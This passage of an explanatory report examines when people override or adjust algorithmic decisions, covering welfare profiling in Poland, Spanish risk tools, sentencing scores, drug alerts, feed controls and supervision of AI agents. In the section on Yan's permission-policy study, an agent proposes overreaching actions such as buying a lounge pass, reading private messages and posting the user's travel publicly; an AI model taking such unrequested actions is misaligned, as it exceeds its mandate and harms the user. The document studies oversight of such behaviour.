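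That appears to conflict with the forecasting experiments, in which the option to adjust raised acceptance before anyone used it. But the forecasters, unlike people who scroll past a slider, had to commit to a model for 20 forecasts with money at stake, and the option gave them some protection in case the model went wrong.

A control can therefore make people more willing to accept a decision even if they never use it, and more satisfied even if the result is no better. An agency that adds a "request a change" button and then receives fewer complaints cannot tell from the complaints alone whether its decisions have improved. It would also need to know how many people pressed the button, how often this changed the decision, and whether the changes were right.

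### Permission rules that people write in advance

People also face the question of whether to let a program's decision stand when they use AI agents, which can send messages, spend money or delete files on their behalf. An agent may do more than its user asked for, and the user can stop an action beforehand only if the system gives them a chance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of giving people that chance.

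The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and trip planning. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for its tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

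One group used ordinary approval prompts and had to allow or deny every action. For another group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let eight go ahead automatically and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that were overreach. The third group set their own rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

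| | Ordinary approval prompts | Review by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions shown in prompts | 238 | 308 | 199 |
| Approved by the participant | 96 (40.3%) | 142 (46.1%) | 133 (66.8%) |
| Carried out automatically | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Share of all overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

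People with their own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people with ordinary prompts. They also blocked less than the group with model review, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. Most of the necessary actions went ahead in all three groups, so the other two designs did not block more overreach simply by blocking everything.

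Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for every category. These rules postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 245 overreaching actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules left 199 to the participants, who approved two-thirds of them.

The extra approvals can account for the whole difference in blocking. If this group had approved 40.3 percent of the actions in their prompts, as the people with ordinary prompts did, they would have approved about 80. With the 15 automatic ones, 95 out of 245 would have gone ahead, so the group would have blocked about 61 percent of overreach, roughly the same as with ordinary prompts.

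Part of the higher approval rate probably comes from which prompts people saw. Someone who chose "never" for private information received no prompt about her messages, though she would probably have refused the request. The people who saw that prompt had chosen "ask" and may have been more open to agreeing. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because in the group with rules, 60 percent of all overreach, including actions that never reached a prompt, went ahead, compared with 40 percent in the group with ordinary prompts.

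Yan did not collect people's reasons, so the cause of the rest of the difference is unknown. Participants who wrote rules may have felt that they had already protected themselves. They may also have taken a prompt as a sign that the system was working as they had asked, and so looked less closely at the action. The groups were small, and Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the initial random assignment. Among the 94 participants from the original assignment, people with their own rules blocked 25 points less overreach than people with ordinary prompts, but the rules group included only 16 of the 94.

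Approving an action that goes beyond the task isn't always a mistake, since someone may be glad of $12 travel insurance she didn't ask for. Participants' answers to questions before the day began, such as whether an assistant should buy an optional extra on its own, are a better indication of reluctance. In the rules group, 56 of the overreaching actions that came back as prompts matched something the participant had said the agent should never do. Participants approved 24 of them, or 43 percent, and about half of the group did so at least once. They may have changed their minds when they saw the specific case, or gone along with something they still disliked. At the end, participants were asked whether they were fine with each action that had gone ahead, but Yan says the study cannot show why people changed their decisions.

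The popularity of "ask" is easier to understand. A "never" rule for deletion would have blocked the agent from deleting both an old work timesheet it had no reason to touch and a duplicate itinerary it had to delete. Participants also had to write each rule without knowing what the agent would try to do. For private information, "never" would have been the most protective choice because every action involving it turned out to be overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask".

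Narrower rules might help people decide more in advance. Yan suggests that a system could detect when someone repeatedly approves messages to the same person and offer a rule for that person alone, while still asking about new recipients. Over this short day, participants with their own rules spent 129 seconds on rules and prompts, while those with ordinary prompts spent 142 seconds, but the difference was not reliable. A longer trial would be a fairer test of how much time rules save.

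People in all three groups said they felt highly in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably between groups. A survey of how much control users feel would therefore not have shown the difference in what they let through. Because the actions had no real consequences, it is important to check these findings against logs of real agent use, where people's own money and messages are involved.

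### Which parts of an interface help people make changes

Scaffolding refers to interface features that help people change a result. These features can make the option to change it visible, offer ready alternatives, preview the effect of a change, and make the change easy to undo. Designers who cannot build all of them would benefit from knowing which ones matter, but most experiments have tested them in combination or compared a working control for changing the result with no such control.

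A fair test of a visible option would give everyone the same power to change a result but show only some people a button for doing so. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test this, because their groups differed in what they could change as well as in what they saw. Hsu and colleagues came closer, since they could examine people who saw a slider but did not use it. Those people were no more satisfied with their feed. But nobody in that experiment had a decision to override, so a visible button might still lead a caseworker to correct more errors.

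None of the experiments described here isolates the effect of offering people ready-made alternatives. Yan's participants could allow or deny a public post about their trip, but the interface did not offer to send the news to a few friends instead. The clickable grid in the snack-sharing study let groups build their own alternatives but did not suggest any. Cheng and Chouldechova let people choose among training algorithms, but only before there was a result to disagree with. An experimenter could isolate the effect by giving two groups of caseworkers the same override button and showing one group several alternative decisions beside it. The list would need to include good alternatives, because people may pick from it without considering options it leaves out.

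Researchers have built previews but have not tested their effects separately. The snack-sharing grid showed how each move would change everyone's score, and the slider used by the citizens' committee in Winterthur showed which projects would receive money. Every participant had the preview, so we can't compare them with people who didn't. Previews may have mixed effects, since some people used the grid's scores to find a better division and others felt unable to argue with them. For permission rules, Yan proposes showing users which actions "ask" would send back to them and about how often this would happen. That might persuade more people to choose "allow" or "never", but Yan has not tested it.

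Undo has also not been tested separately. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions so that users can cancel them, and an option to reverse them afterwards. Gomez and colleagues let people change their answers before moving to the next bird, and people did so in only 7 of 672 cases. But they learned nothing new after answering, so they had little reason to reconsider. Undo should be more useful when people discover a mistake later, for example when a bank statement shows a lounge pass they didn't want.

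An undo button could also make people less careful at the start, because they expect to be able to fix things later. If they then forget to check, more unwanted actions will stand than without the button. An experiment on undo therefore needs to count the unwanted actions still in place at the end, as well as how many people approve an action or press the button.

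## Professionals who may override deployed systems

People at work make decisions under pressures that most experiments leave out, such as long queues and supervisors who can check their records. Poland's system for sorting unemployed people offers evidence of how these pressures can affect decisions, because researchers obtained ministry statistics and the staff handbook, and interviewed both staff and unemployed people.

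### How Poland sorted unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres assigned each unemployed person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Profile I was for people likely to find work soon, who needed little support. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of services. Those in profile III could only join optional programmes or use outsourced services, and most local offices offered few of either. *Profiling von Arbeitslosen* (2018), published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that 2 percent of people were assigned to profile I, 65 percent to profile II and 33 percent to profile III.

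The software used the answers to 24 questions. Eight came from records the job centre already held, such as age, sex, education and time out of work. A clerk interviewed the person and chose the rest from lists of set answers. Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant the person seemed harder to employ. The software combined the points into two scores, for "distance from the labour market" and readiness to work, then compared these with fixed boundaries to propose a profile.

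The lists of answers did not cover everything people said. One question asked what made it difficult to take up work, and its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record. The ministry advised clerks to hide the lists from the people they interviewed, in case anyone tried to game the system. One man told researchers that he did not know which profile he had, or what the profiles were.

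When the software proposed a profile, the clerk could accept it or choose another. To choose another, she had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that she "should remember that all the changes of profiles are registered in the system" (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*).

### Why clerks rarely changed a profile

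Clerks changed 0.58 percent of profiles, according to early ministry figures. Another figure for the system is below 4 percent. Yet 49.3 percent of clerks had changed a profile at least once, so many of them knew how to do it but rarely did.

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, gives two reasons why clerks left the system's decisions in place. Most lacked the time to consider each result in detail, and they feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

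Clerks had very little time for each person. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every clerk doing this work. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes. In 2015 more than two-thirds took four minutes or less, which left about 15 seconds for each question the clerk had to ask. If typing a justification took another four minutes, changing a profile would double the time spent on that person.

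The typed justification also created a record that the ministry could inspect. In terms of the earlier model, the form raised both the effort of overriding and the extra blame for a mistake, so the Polish figures can't show which discouraged clerks more. A job centre could have tested this by keeping the record but replacing the typed text with a single click.

Clerks may also have seen overriding as a way to catch dishonest applicants, because that is how the ministry presented it. The handbook said they could change a profile when they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and answers. Clerks had less encouragement to override a profile when they trusted the applicant but doubted the formula.

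Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that earlier research focused on the mental shortcuts that lead people to rely too much on software, and neglected the setting in which those people work. Her study of the Polish system identifies four kinds of influence on how staff oversee it: policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology itself. The typed justification belongs to more than one of these, since the ministry wanted consistent decisions and built that aim into the software.

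### Changes that the log did not count

Clerks could also influence a profile without overriding it. They decided how to ask each question and which answer to tick, and the software recorded the resulting profile as automatic. When a homeless person gave a reason not on the list, some clerks ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" as the nearest match. Others made sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score.

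*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), a later article by the same two researchers, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it openly, and that some worked around it instead. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that staff sometimes adjusted a profile to meet the unemployed person's expectations.

A clerk who changes an answer to get the profile she wants has acted on her disagreement, but the log shows that she accepted the software's result. The true rate of departures was therefore higher than 0.58 percent, though nobody knows by how much. A workaround also leaves no justification for anyone to check. If many clerks avoid the official route, the people who maintain the software never learn that homelessness is missing from its list of answers.

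It is hard to say whether the changes clerks made, openly or not, led to better decisions, though there were probably plenty of mistakes to correct. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, conclude that the system failed basic methodological standards because its data were unreliable and its designers fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance. Internal ministry documents show, for example, that the designers tuned the formula to put about 60 percent of people in profile II and 20 percent in each of the others.

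A formula built to produce set proportions of each profile provides no independent standard for judging whether a profile is correct. To find out whether overrides helped, the ministry would have needed to compare how many people found work among similar people whose profiles clerks had and had not changed. Some departures from the formula probably did harm. For example, a clerk who steered every homeless person into profile III cut them off from most of the available help.

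In an official evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless for their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed. (GISWatch attributes the 44 percent to individual staff.) These figures do not show how many profiles clerks thought were wrong, because a clerk can find a tool useless and still agree with most of its results. The government agreed to scrap the system by December 2019, after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data profiling used.

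### Two Spanish systems with similar figures

Spanish officials have given figures for two risk assessment systems. VioGén, run by the Interior Ministry, estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him to the police. RisCanvi, used in Catalan prisons since 2009, estimates the risk that an inmate will reoffend, harm himself, attack others in prison or break the terms of his release.

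| System | Published figure | What a change involved |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Clerks changed 0.58% of profiles | Typing a justification, after a warning that the software records changes |
| VioGén | Police left about 95% of risk scores as they were | Writing an additional report; officers could only raise the score |
| RisCanvi | Staff chose the same risk level as the software in at least 95% of cases, by an official's estimate | A validator, a staff member who checks the result, choosing a different level |

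The figures measure different things and come from sources of different quality. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* takes the 95 percent figure for VioGén from a 2014 study. Officials gave the same number a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). They may have counted again or repeated the old figure.

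### VioGén: officers who could only raise the risk

When a woman reports violence, a police officer fills in VioGén's questionnaire, and the software assigns her case one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Each level brings set measures. Officers occasionally check on women at the lowest levels discreetly, while those at the highest may get an alarm button. According to *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026), a critical legal article, an officer who disagrees with the level may raise it but not lower it, and must give the reasons in an additional report.

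Because officers can raise scores but not lower them, the log omits cases where they think a score is too high. Suppose officers see 1,000 scores and think 50 are too low and 100 too high. If they raise all 50, the override rate is 5 percent, although they disagree with 15 percent of the scores and have made every change they are allowed to make.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, interprets the 95 percent as a sign that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation and defer to it. That may be right, but the figure could be just as high if officers agreed with most scores. Eticas also cites work suggesting that officers are less willing to question the score when their workload rises. This is better evidence of deference, because a heavier workload shouldn't make the scores any more accurate.

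Martínez Cristóbal's explanation is what he calls defensive administration, in which officials follow the software to protect themselves. One of his examples is an official who would be blamed if she lowered an alert and the man attacked again. But he also reports that police using VioGén can raise the risk level and cannot lower it. Raising it is the cautious choice, and people are usually blamed less for caution. Fear of blame is therefore a weaker explanation for VioGén than for the Polish profiles, and the extra report and the workload are probably stronger ones.

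Leaving a low score in place can be fatal. According to Interior Ministry figures reported by The Star, about 8 percent of women assessed at negligible risk and 14 percent of those at low risk reported being harmed again. Since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review of 98 of these killings found that 55 of the women had scores of negligible or low risk.

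Those 55 cases show that the software missed danger, but not that officers noticed it. If most women receive low scores, many of those killed will have had low scores even when the software ranks risk fairly well. A reviewer would need to look in each file for something the officer knew that the questionnaire did not cover. It would also help to know what happened to the women whose scores officers raised. If men attacked these women less often than they attacked similar women with unchanged scores, the overrides probably protected some of them.

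### RisCanvi: how often staff and software agree

Prison staff interview inmates about every six months and enter what they find into RisCanvi, software that rates each inmate's risk as low, medium or high. The short version uses 10 items, and the full version, for inmates who seem riskier or have committed violent crimes, uses 43. About 100 of the 750 staff who work with RisCanvi act as validators, who check whether the risk level fits the information entered.

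Jordi Camps, an official at the Catalan justice department, gave the 95 percent estimate in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. The estimate covers agreement on the risk level, not on what happens to the inmate. Camps said that a low score does not guarantee release and a high one does not prevent it, so staff and judges can accept the score and still make a decision it does not favor. Martínez Cristóbal argues that judges rarely feel free to do this, because they would face criticism if they released a high-risk inmate who then reoffended. He does not count how often they depart from the score.

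RisCanvi's accuracy figures help explain what agreement with it means. According to an official 2014 report, 77 percent of the inmates who reoffended had received a medium or high score (the tool's sensitivity), and 57 percent of those who did not reoffend had received a low one (its specificity). The table applies these rates to 1,000 hypothetical inmates, of whom 110 reoffend.

| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Share who reoffend |
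|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score | 85 | 383 | 18% |
| Low score | 25 | 507 | 5% |

Of the 468 people with a medium or high score, 383 do not reoffend. This matches an outside researcher's finding, from the same report, that 82 percent of the tool's predictions of reoffending were wrong. But validators who accepted all 468 scores would not necessarily make 383 mistakes, because people with a medium or high score are almost four times as likely to reoffend as people with a low one. A validator can reasonably agree that someone's risk is raised even if that person will probably not reoffend. A judge causes harm later if he or she treats a medium score as a prediction that the person will commit a crime.

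Designers have since adjusted the tool to produce fewer false alarms. Martínez Cristóbal reports that a 2024 audit by the company Dribia Data Research found that the tool misses many risks as a result. The full version missed 72 percent of the inmates who went on to reoffend violently. The Catalan government told the newspaper Ara that the audit had found "a robust predictive capacity" and that the tool succeeds 75 to 80 percent of the time (*Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment*). Both accounts could be accurate, because when few inmates reoffend violently, a tool can be right about most inmates and still miss most of those who do.

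It is unclear whether more overrides would have improved these assessments. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi under another name. Participants, including professionals who worked with the original tool, predicted whether people leaving prison would return within two years for a new crime, and they were more accurate with the algorithm's help. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi for years, describes it as about as accurate as human experts and more lenient than prison officials.

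Overriding the score more often is unlikely to help unless staff pick the right cases. Officials who are stricter than the tool will tend to raise scores when they disagree. That could catch some violent inmates the tool misses, but it would also keep more harmless people in prison.

### Call screeners who noticed wrong scores

Green (2021) observes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that human oversight has become a centrepiece of attempts to regulate government algorithms. A useful test of that oversight is whether people override wrong results more often than right ones; a low override rate alone does not prove that it has failed. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to compare override rates for wrong and right results.

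Staff at a county child-welfare hotline decide whether the county should investigate callers' allegations of child abuse or neglect. An algorithm gives each family a risk score based on county records. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the scores staff saw. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with the decisions staff had made.

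Staff paid attention to the tool, and their decisions changed after the county introduced it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was miscalculated than when it was correct, even when overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

The result is unusually informative because it does not depend on asking staff what they thought. If they had been following scores automatically, they would have followed the wrong ones as often as the right ones. They could do better because they had evidence that the score did not take into account, including what the caller had told them.

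When staff departed from the faulty score, their decisions improved in the sense that they came closer to what the correct score would have recommended. The correct score is itself an estimate and cannot show whether a particular child was in danger. The fault also produced one kind of error, in which the score conflicted with other information staff had. Staff might not notice a bias in the county records, since it would affect the score and the file in the same way.

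### Judges with aims of their own

Virginia gives judges risk scores when they sentence people convicted of certain felonies, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges do not have to follow the scores. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter sentences for people with low ones. But judges often departed from the scores and seemed to use them less over time.

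Many of the departures involved young defendants, who tend to score high because they are more likely to reoffend. Judges systematically treated them more leniently than the scores suggested. Judges have long seen youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame for their actions.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that using the scores reduced reoffending, and they attribute this partly to the judges' discretion. If the only aim of sentencing is to prevent crime, the judges' leniency towards young people was probably a mistake. If a sentence should also reflect how much a person deserves punishment, the judges were correcting for something the score ignores. Whether these overrides improved decisions therefore depends on what sentencing should aim to do, which cannot be determined from the sentencing data.

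The judges also disagreed for a different reason than the Allegheny call screeners. A call screener who rejected a miscalculated score thought it overstated or understated the family's risk. A judge could accept that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still refuse to give him a longer prison sentence. More accurate scores would have helped the call screener but would not have changed the judge's mind.

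### Clinicians who dismiss most alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors when a drug might interact with another, trigger an allergy or need a different dose. Doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), a review, found override rates from about half of alerts to nearly all of them.

Dismissing a drug alert takes little effort and lets the doctor go ahead with the prescription she had already chosen. With many alerts, she only has to click past the warning or pick a reason from a list. In a Polish job centre, by contrast, the software's profile stood unless the clerk acted. Both the doctor and the clerk usually take the quickest route through the task, which leads the doctor to reject the software's warning and the clerk to keep its profile.

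Doctors also see many alerts that are irrelevant to the patient. Someone who has clicked past dozens of pointless warnings in a morning may click past the next one without reading it. This habit, known as alert fatigue, can produce a high override rate without much independent judgement.

*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji et al., 2014) checked whether doctors had been right to dismiss alerts. Doctors were usually right to dismiss allergy alerts, for example because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, but usually wrong to dismiss advice about adjusting a drug for patients with poor kidney function. A hospital that tried to reduce overrides of every type of alert would make doctors spend more time on useless allergy warnings. It would do better to remove those and make the kidney warnings harder to miss.

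### What separates the cases

Independent information probably matters most in whether professionals override a system. The call screeners had it, and so did the NHS radiologists who became comfortable overriding their X-ray software. A Polish clerk who had spent five minutes reading out questions knew little beyond what she had entered into the software. Even with a one-click override, she would have needed longer interviews to have a reason to use it.

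Overriding the algorithm is also harder in some systems than in others, but this can't fully explain how staff behave. Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides, which is at least as demanding as typing a justification, and they still caught many wrong scores. Needing approval may deter staff less when they have specific evidence to show the supervisor. The Polish clerk had to justify her change to a ministry that had promoted the algorithm as more objective than its staff.

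Blame depends on the job as well as the decision. Judges have the legal authority to choose a sentence, and they have long given their own reasons. A clerk answers to a supervisor, and her software notifies her that it is keeping a record. A doctor who dismisses an alert can be blamed if the patient is harmed, but she is keeping her own prescription, which she would have had to defend anyway.

These explanations come from comparing systems that differ in several ways at once. Judges and clerks differ in training, status and job security as well as in how they might be blamed. To find out how much each factor matters, an agency would have to change only that factor for some of its staff.

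### How Zara changed what its managers saw

During clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, software recommended prices for unsold clothes, and managers could accept them or set their own. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) analysed several of these sales to see when managers followed the recommendations.

Managers followed the software's recommended prices more often when it predicted that a product would sell out before the end of the sale than when it predicted leftover stock. Caro and de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to managers paying most attention to stock and sales, while the software was designed to maximize revenue.

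A made-up example shows how those aims can conflict. A store has 100 coats left. At 60 euros it would sell 70 of them and earn 4,200 euros. At 40 euros it would sell all 100 and earn 4,000. The software recommends 60 euros, but a manager who is watching the stock sees 30 unsold coats and cuts the price.

Zara made two changes that drew managers' attention to revenue. Managers then followed the recommendations more often, and revenue rose. They kept the same power to set prices, so neither increase came from taking control away from them. However, the comparison uses real sales rather than a laboratory experiment, so other things may also have changed from one sale to the next.

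Workload had mixed effects. When managers of Zara's own stores had more prices to set, they departed from the recommendations more often, while franchise managers showed a weak tendency to depart from them less often. Being busy may make people defer to VioGén, but it does not always make people defer to software. Busy people tend to do whatever is easiest, and for an experienced manager that could be pricing the way she did before she had the software.

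At Zara, fewer overrides meant better results by the company's own measure, because the software was good at achieving the company's one goal. The same method could do harm in a job centre. If a screen showed clerks only how quickly they processed people, they would probably accept even more profiles. A screen that showed which services a person would lose in profile III might lead clerks to question more profiles, but Poland ended the system without trying such a screen.

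## How consumers and users of AI agents use the controls they have

Someone who changes her own social media feed, or stops an AI agent working on her own files, doesn't need a supervisor's approval and won't be disciplined if she is wrong. Consumers also often say they want more control over software. It is harder to find out how much they use the control they already have, because the companies that run these products hold most of the records.

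### What people want from a chatbot's hidden instructions

Most chatbots follow a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer that takes priority over what the user types. Users usually can't see these instructions, which might set the chatbot's tone or tell it to refuse certain requests.

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, asked 109 people whether they wanted any influence over these instructions. Of these people, 78.9 percent did, 12.8 percent did not, and the rest only wanted to know how the developer had designed the instructions.

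Only 8.3 percent of people wanted complete control through unrestricted editing, while 20.2 percent wanted to set preferences and 14.7 percent wanted to pick from ready-made options. One participant, who doubted that their own changes would improve the answers, wrote, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI." Dietvorst and colleagues had similarly found that people wanted some control over forecasts, but not necessarily more of it.

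Another 13.8 percent wanted the instructions to adapt to them automatically. This would let them have influence without using a control, so even a complete record of their clicks would not show what they wanted.

The survey measured what people said they wanted, and ticking a box takes less effort than changing a setting. The most popular place for the controls was a settings menu, chosen by 47 percent, but people have to remember that the menu exists and look for it. The participants were also keen users of AI, and 44 percent used it at least daily. A company could compare such answers with behaviour by counting how many customers open an existing menu for tone or personality and change a setting.

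### Why people might not change their feed

Facebook and Instagram normally choose posts by profiling, which means using data about a person to predict what will interest her. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer an alternative that does not use profiling, such as a feed with the newest posts first. The share of users who switch would be a good test of whether people use the control they say they want.

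Reliable figures on how often people use these controls are hard to find, even for regulators. Fabbri (2026), in *Ineffective by design*, reports that in August 2025 the European Commission sought outside experts to help it learn how often people adjust their recommendations or switch to a feed without profiling. Almost a year later, Fabbri still considered it an open question whether people would use more control if they had it.

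A low figure could have several explanations. Some people like the profiled feed, and others may not know that software selects their posts. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (Eiband, Völkel and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier study by Eslami and colleagues in which 62.5 percent of participants did not know this about Facebook and had assumed that friends and family were hiding posts from them. More people probably know now, but anyone who is unaware of the selection has no reason to look for a setting to change it.

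The effort needed to reach a control could also explain why few people use it. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of how 53 apps and programs presented new AI features. Companies often gave these features the best positions on the screen but put the setting that stops companies from training AI on personal data among many others. On X, reaching that setting took five steps. If one person in five gave up at each step, about a third of those who started would finish. The examples are not a representative sample, and Beignon and colleagues did not measure how many people gave up.

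People may also stop using a control because it did little when they tried it. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation tested the buttons YouTube offers for rejecting a recommendation, such as "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". Volunteers installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting videos, which sent YouTube a different one of these signals for each group, or nothing for a control group. Even with the most effective signal, YouTube still recommended many videos similar to the ones volunteers had rejected. Liu, Wu and Resnick later tested the buttons with automated accounts and found that "Not interested" worked well on YouTube's home page but had little effect on the suggestions beside a video.

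Logs could help separate these explanations, because people who give up on a weak control will have used it a few times first, while people who never found it will not have used it. Hsu and colleagues found that a control that does nothing can slightly raise satisfaction, but someone who keeps seeing videos she has rejected has good evidence that the button isn't working.

### The Dutch case about feeds that reset

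A court in Amsterdam has considered what makes a choice of feed usable. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shortly before the Dutch parliamentary elections of October 2025. According to Bits of Freedom (2025), Meta had hidden the feed that doesn't use profiling behind a logo, and people who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. The apps also returned to the profiled feed when someone reopened them or moved between sections.

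On 2 October the district court ruled that Meta had broken the Digital Services Act. According to Fabbri, the judges rejected the idea that people deliberately choose profiling again when they move to another part of the app. They said that making people repeat their choice each time "leads to choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy.

The court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice after she closes the app or visits another section. It also told Meta to make the alternative directly and easily accessible where it was not, including on Facebook's home page and in Reels, the short-video section, on both platforms. The judges pointed to the comments section as a model, where people could choose between "For you" and "Latest".

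Resetting also makes usage logs a misleading measure of what people want. Suppose someone who prefers the newest posts first opens Instagram ten times a day. She switches feeds on the first visit and doesn't bother on the other nine. She has then used the profiled feed on 90 percent of her visits, and Meta could take this as evidence that she likes it. If the app kept her choice, she would use the chronological feed on every visit.

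Meta had argued that any measures should end after the election and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. The court gave it two weeks to make them, with a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day it was late, up to 5 million. The appeal court then suspended enforcement until the end of December, so Meta did not have to change anything before the vote. Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, for all but around 4 percent of users, who would have to wait until mid-March.

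On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld both orders in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros, which Meta would reach after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Meta had withdrawn its objections to the finding that it broke the law, but only for this appeal. A spokesperson told reporters that Meta was confident it complied and would challenge the ruling in full proceedings, according to CNA's *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds*.

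In parts of Instagram, people reach the feed without profiling through a small downward arrow beside the words "For you". Bits of Freedom argued that this was not clear enough. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against the group on this point because the arrow is a common sign for a drop-down menu. That is plausible, but someone can recognise a menu without guessing that it contains a different feed. A simple test would be to ask people to find the feed without profiling and count how many succeed.

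The judges also did not rule on the features that people lose when they switch, because Bits of Freedom had complained about this loss without attaching a claim to it. A person who would lose easy access to her messages could reasonably stay with profiling, even if she could switch permanently with one click.

Checking whether Meta had obeyed the orders took months. In Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), a policy adviser explains that Meta often shows different users different versions of a screen to see which works best. When the old design appeared, the group could not tell whether this was an experiment, a bug or a failure to comply. By August it believed that Meta was following all the orders.

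Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands, so anyone with access to Meta's data can compare them with users elsewhere in Europe. If many more Dutch users stayed with the alternative feed after January, while use elsewhere hardly changed, the old design had probably been discouraging them from doing so.

### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

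AI agents leave more detailed records of when people step in. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and tests software by editing files and running commands. In early 2026, it required users' approval for each action by default, but users could let actions go ahead automatically and interrupt the agent while it worked.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits changed with experience. It measures interruptions as a share of turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops.

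| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which every action went ahead automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. Users who review each action also have less need to interrupt, because they can stop the agent at the next approval prompt.

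A developer who approves fewer of an agent's actions could oversee it better, even if the log of approvals makes her look less careful. In a hypothetical case, an agent takes 200 actions in an afternoon, and four of them introduce mistakes. One developer approves all 200 individually but stops reading after the first 30 and notices none of the mistakes. Another approves nothing in advance but runs tests every half hour, finds three of the mistakes and has the agent fix them.

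Her method works only if she can undo the mistakes. If one of the four actions had deleted a customer database with no backup, finding out half an hour later would not have helped. In a separate sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, about 0.8 percent seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 200 actions would include one or two irreversible ones, which are the most worth checking beforehand.

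The figures do not show that experienced users catch more mistakes. The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that they don't intervene much more often than new users. Their rate is almost double, but that is only four more interruptions per 100 turns. If experienced users also set longer tasks, they might interrupt less often for the amount of work done. For example, five interruptions in 100 turns of 10 actions each is one per 200 actions, while nine in 100 turns of 20 actions each is one per 222.

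Many interruptions also have nothing to do with disagreement. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 percent were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, 17 percent were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent were because the user already had enough help to continue alone. These shares are approximate because Anthropic's own model classified the reasons for interrupting.

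Anthropic acknowledges other explanations for the rise. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, and some may have always wanted automatic approval but taken time to change the default. The users in the comparison by experience had all signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the study in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from others from the start.

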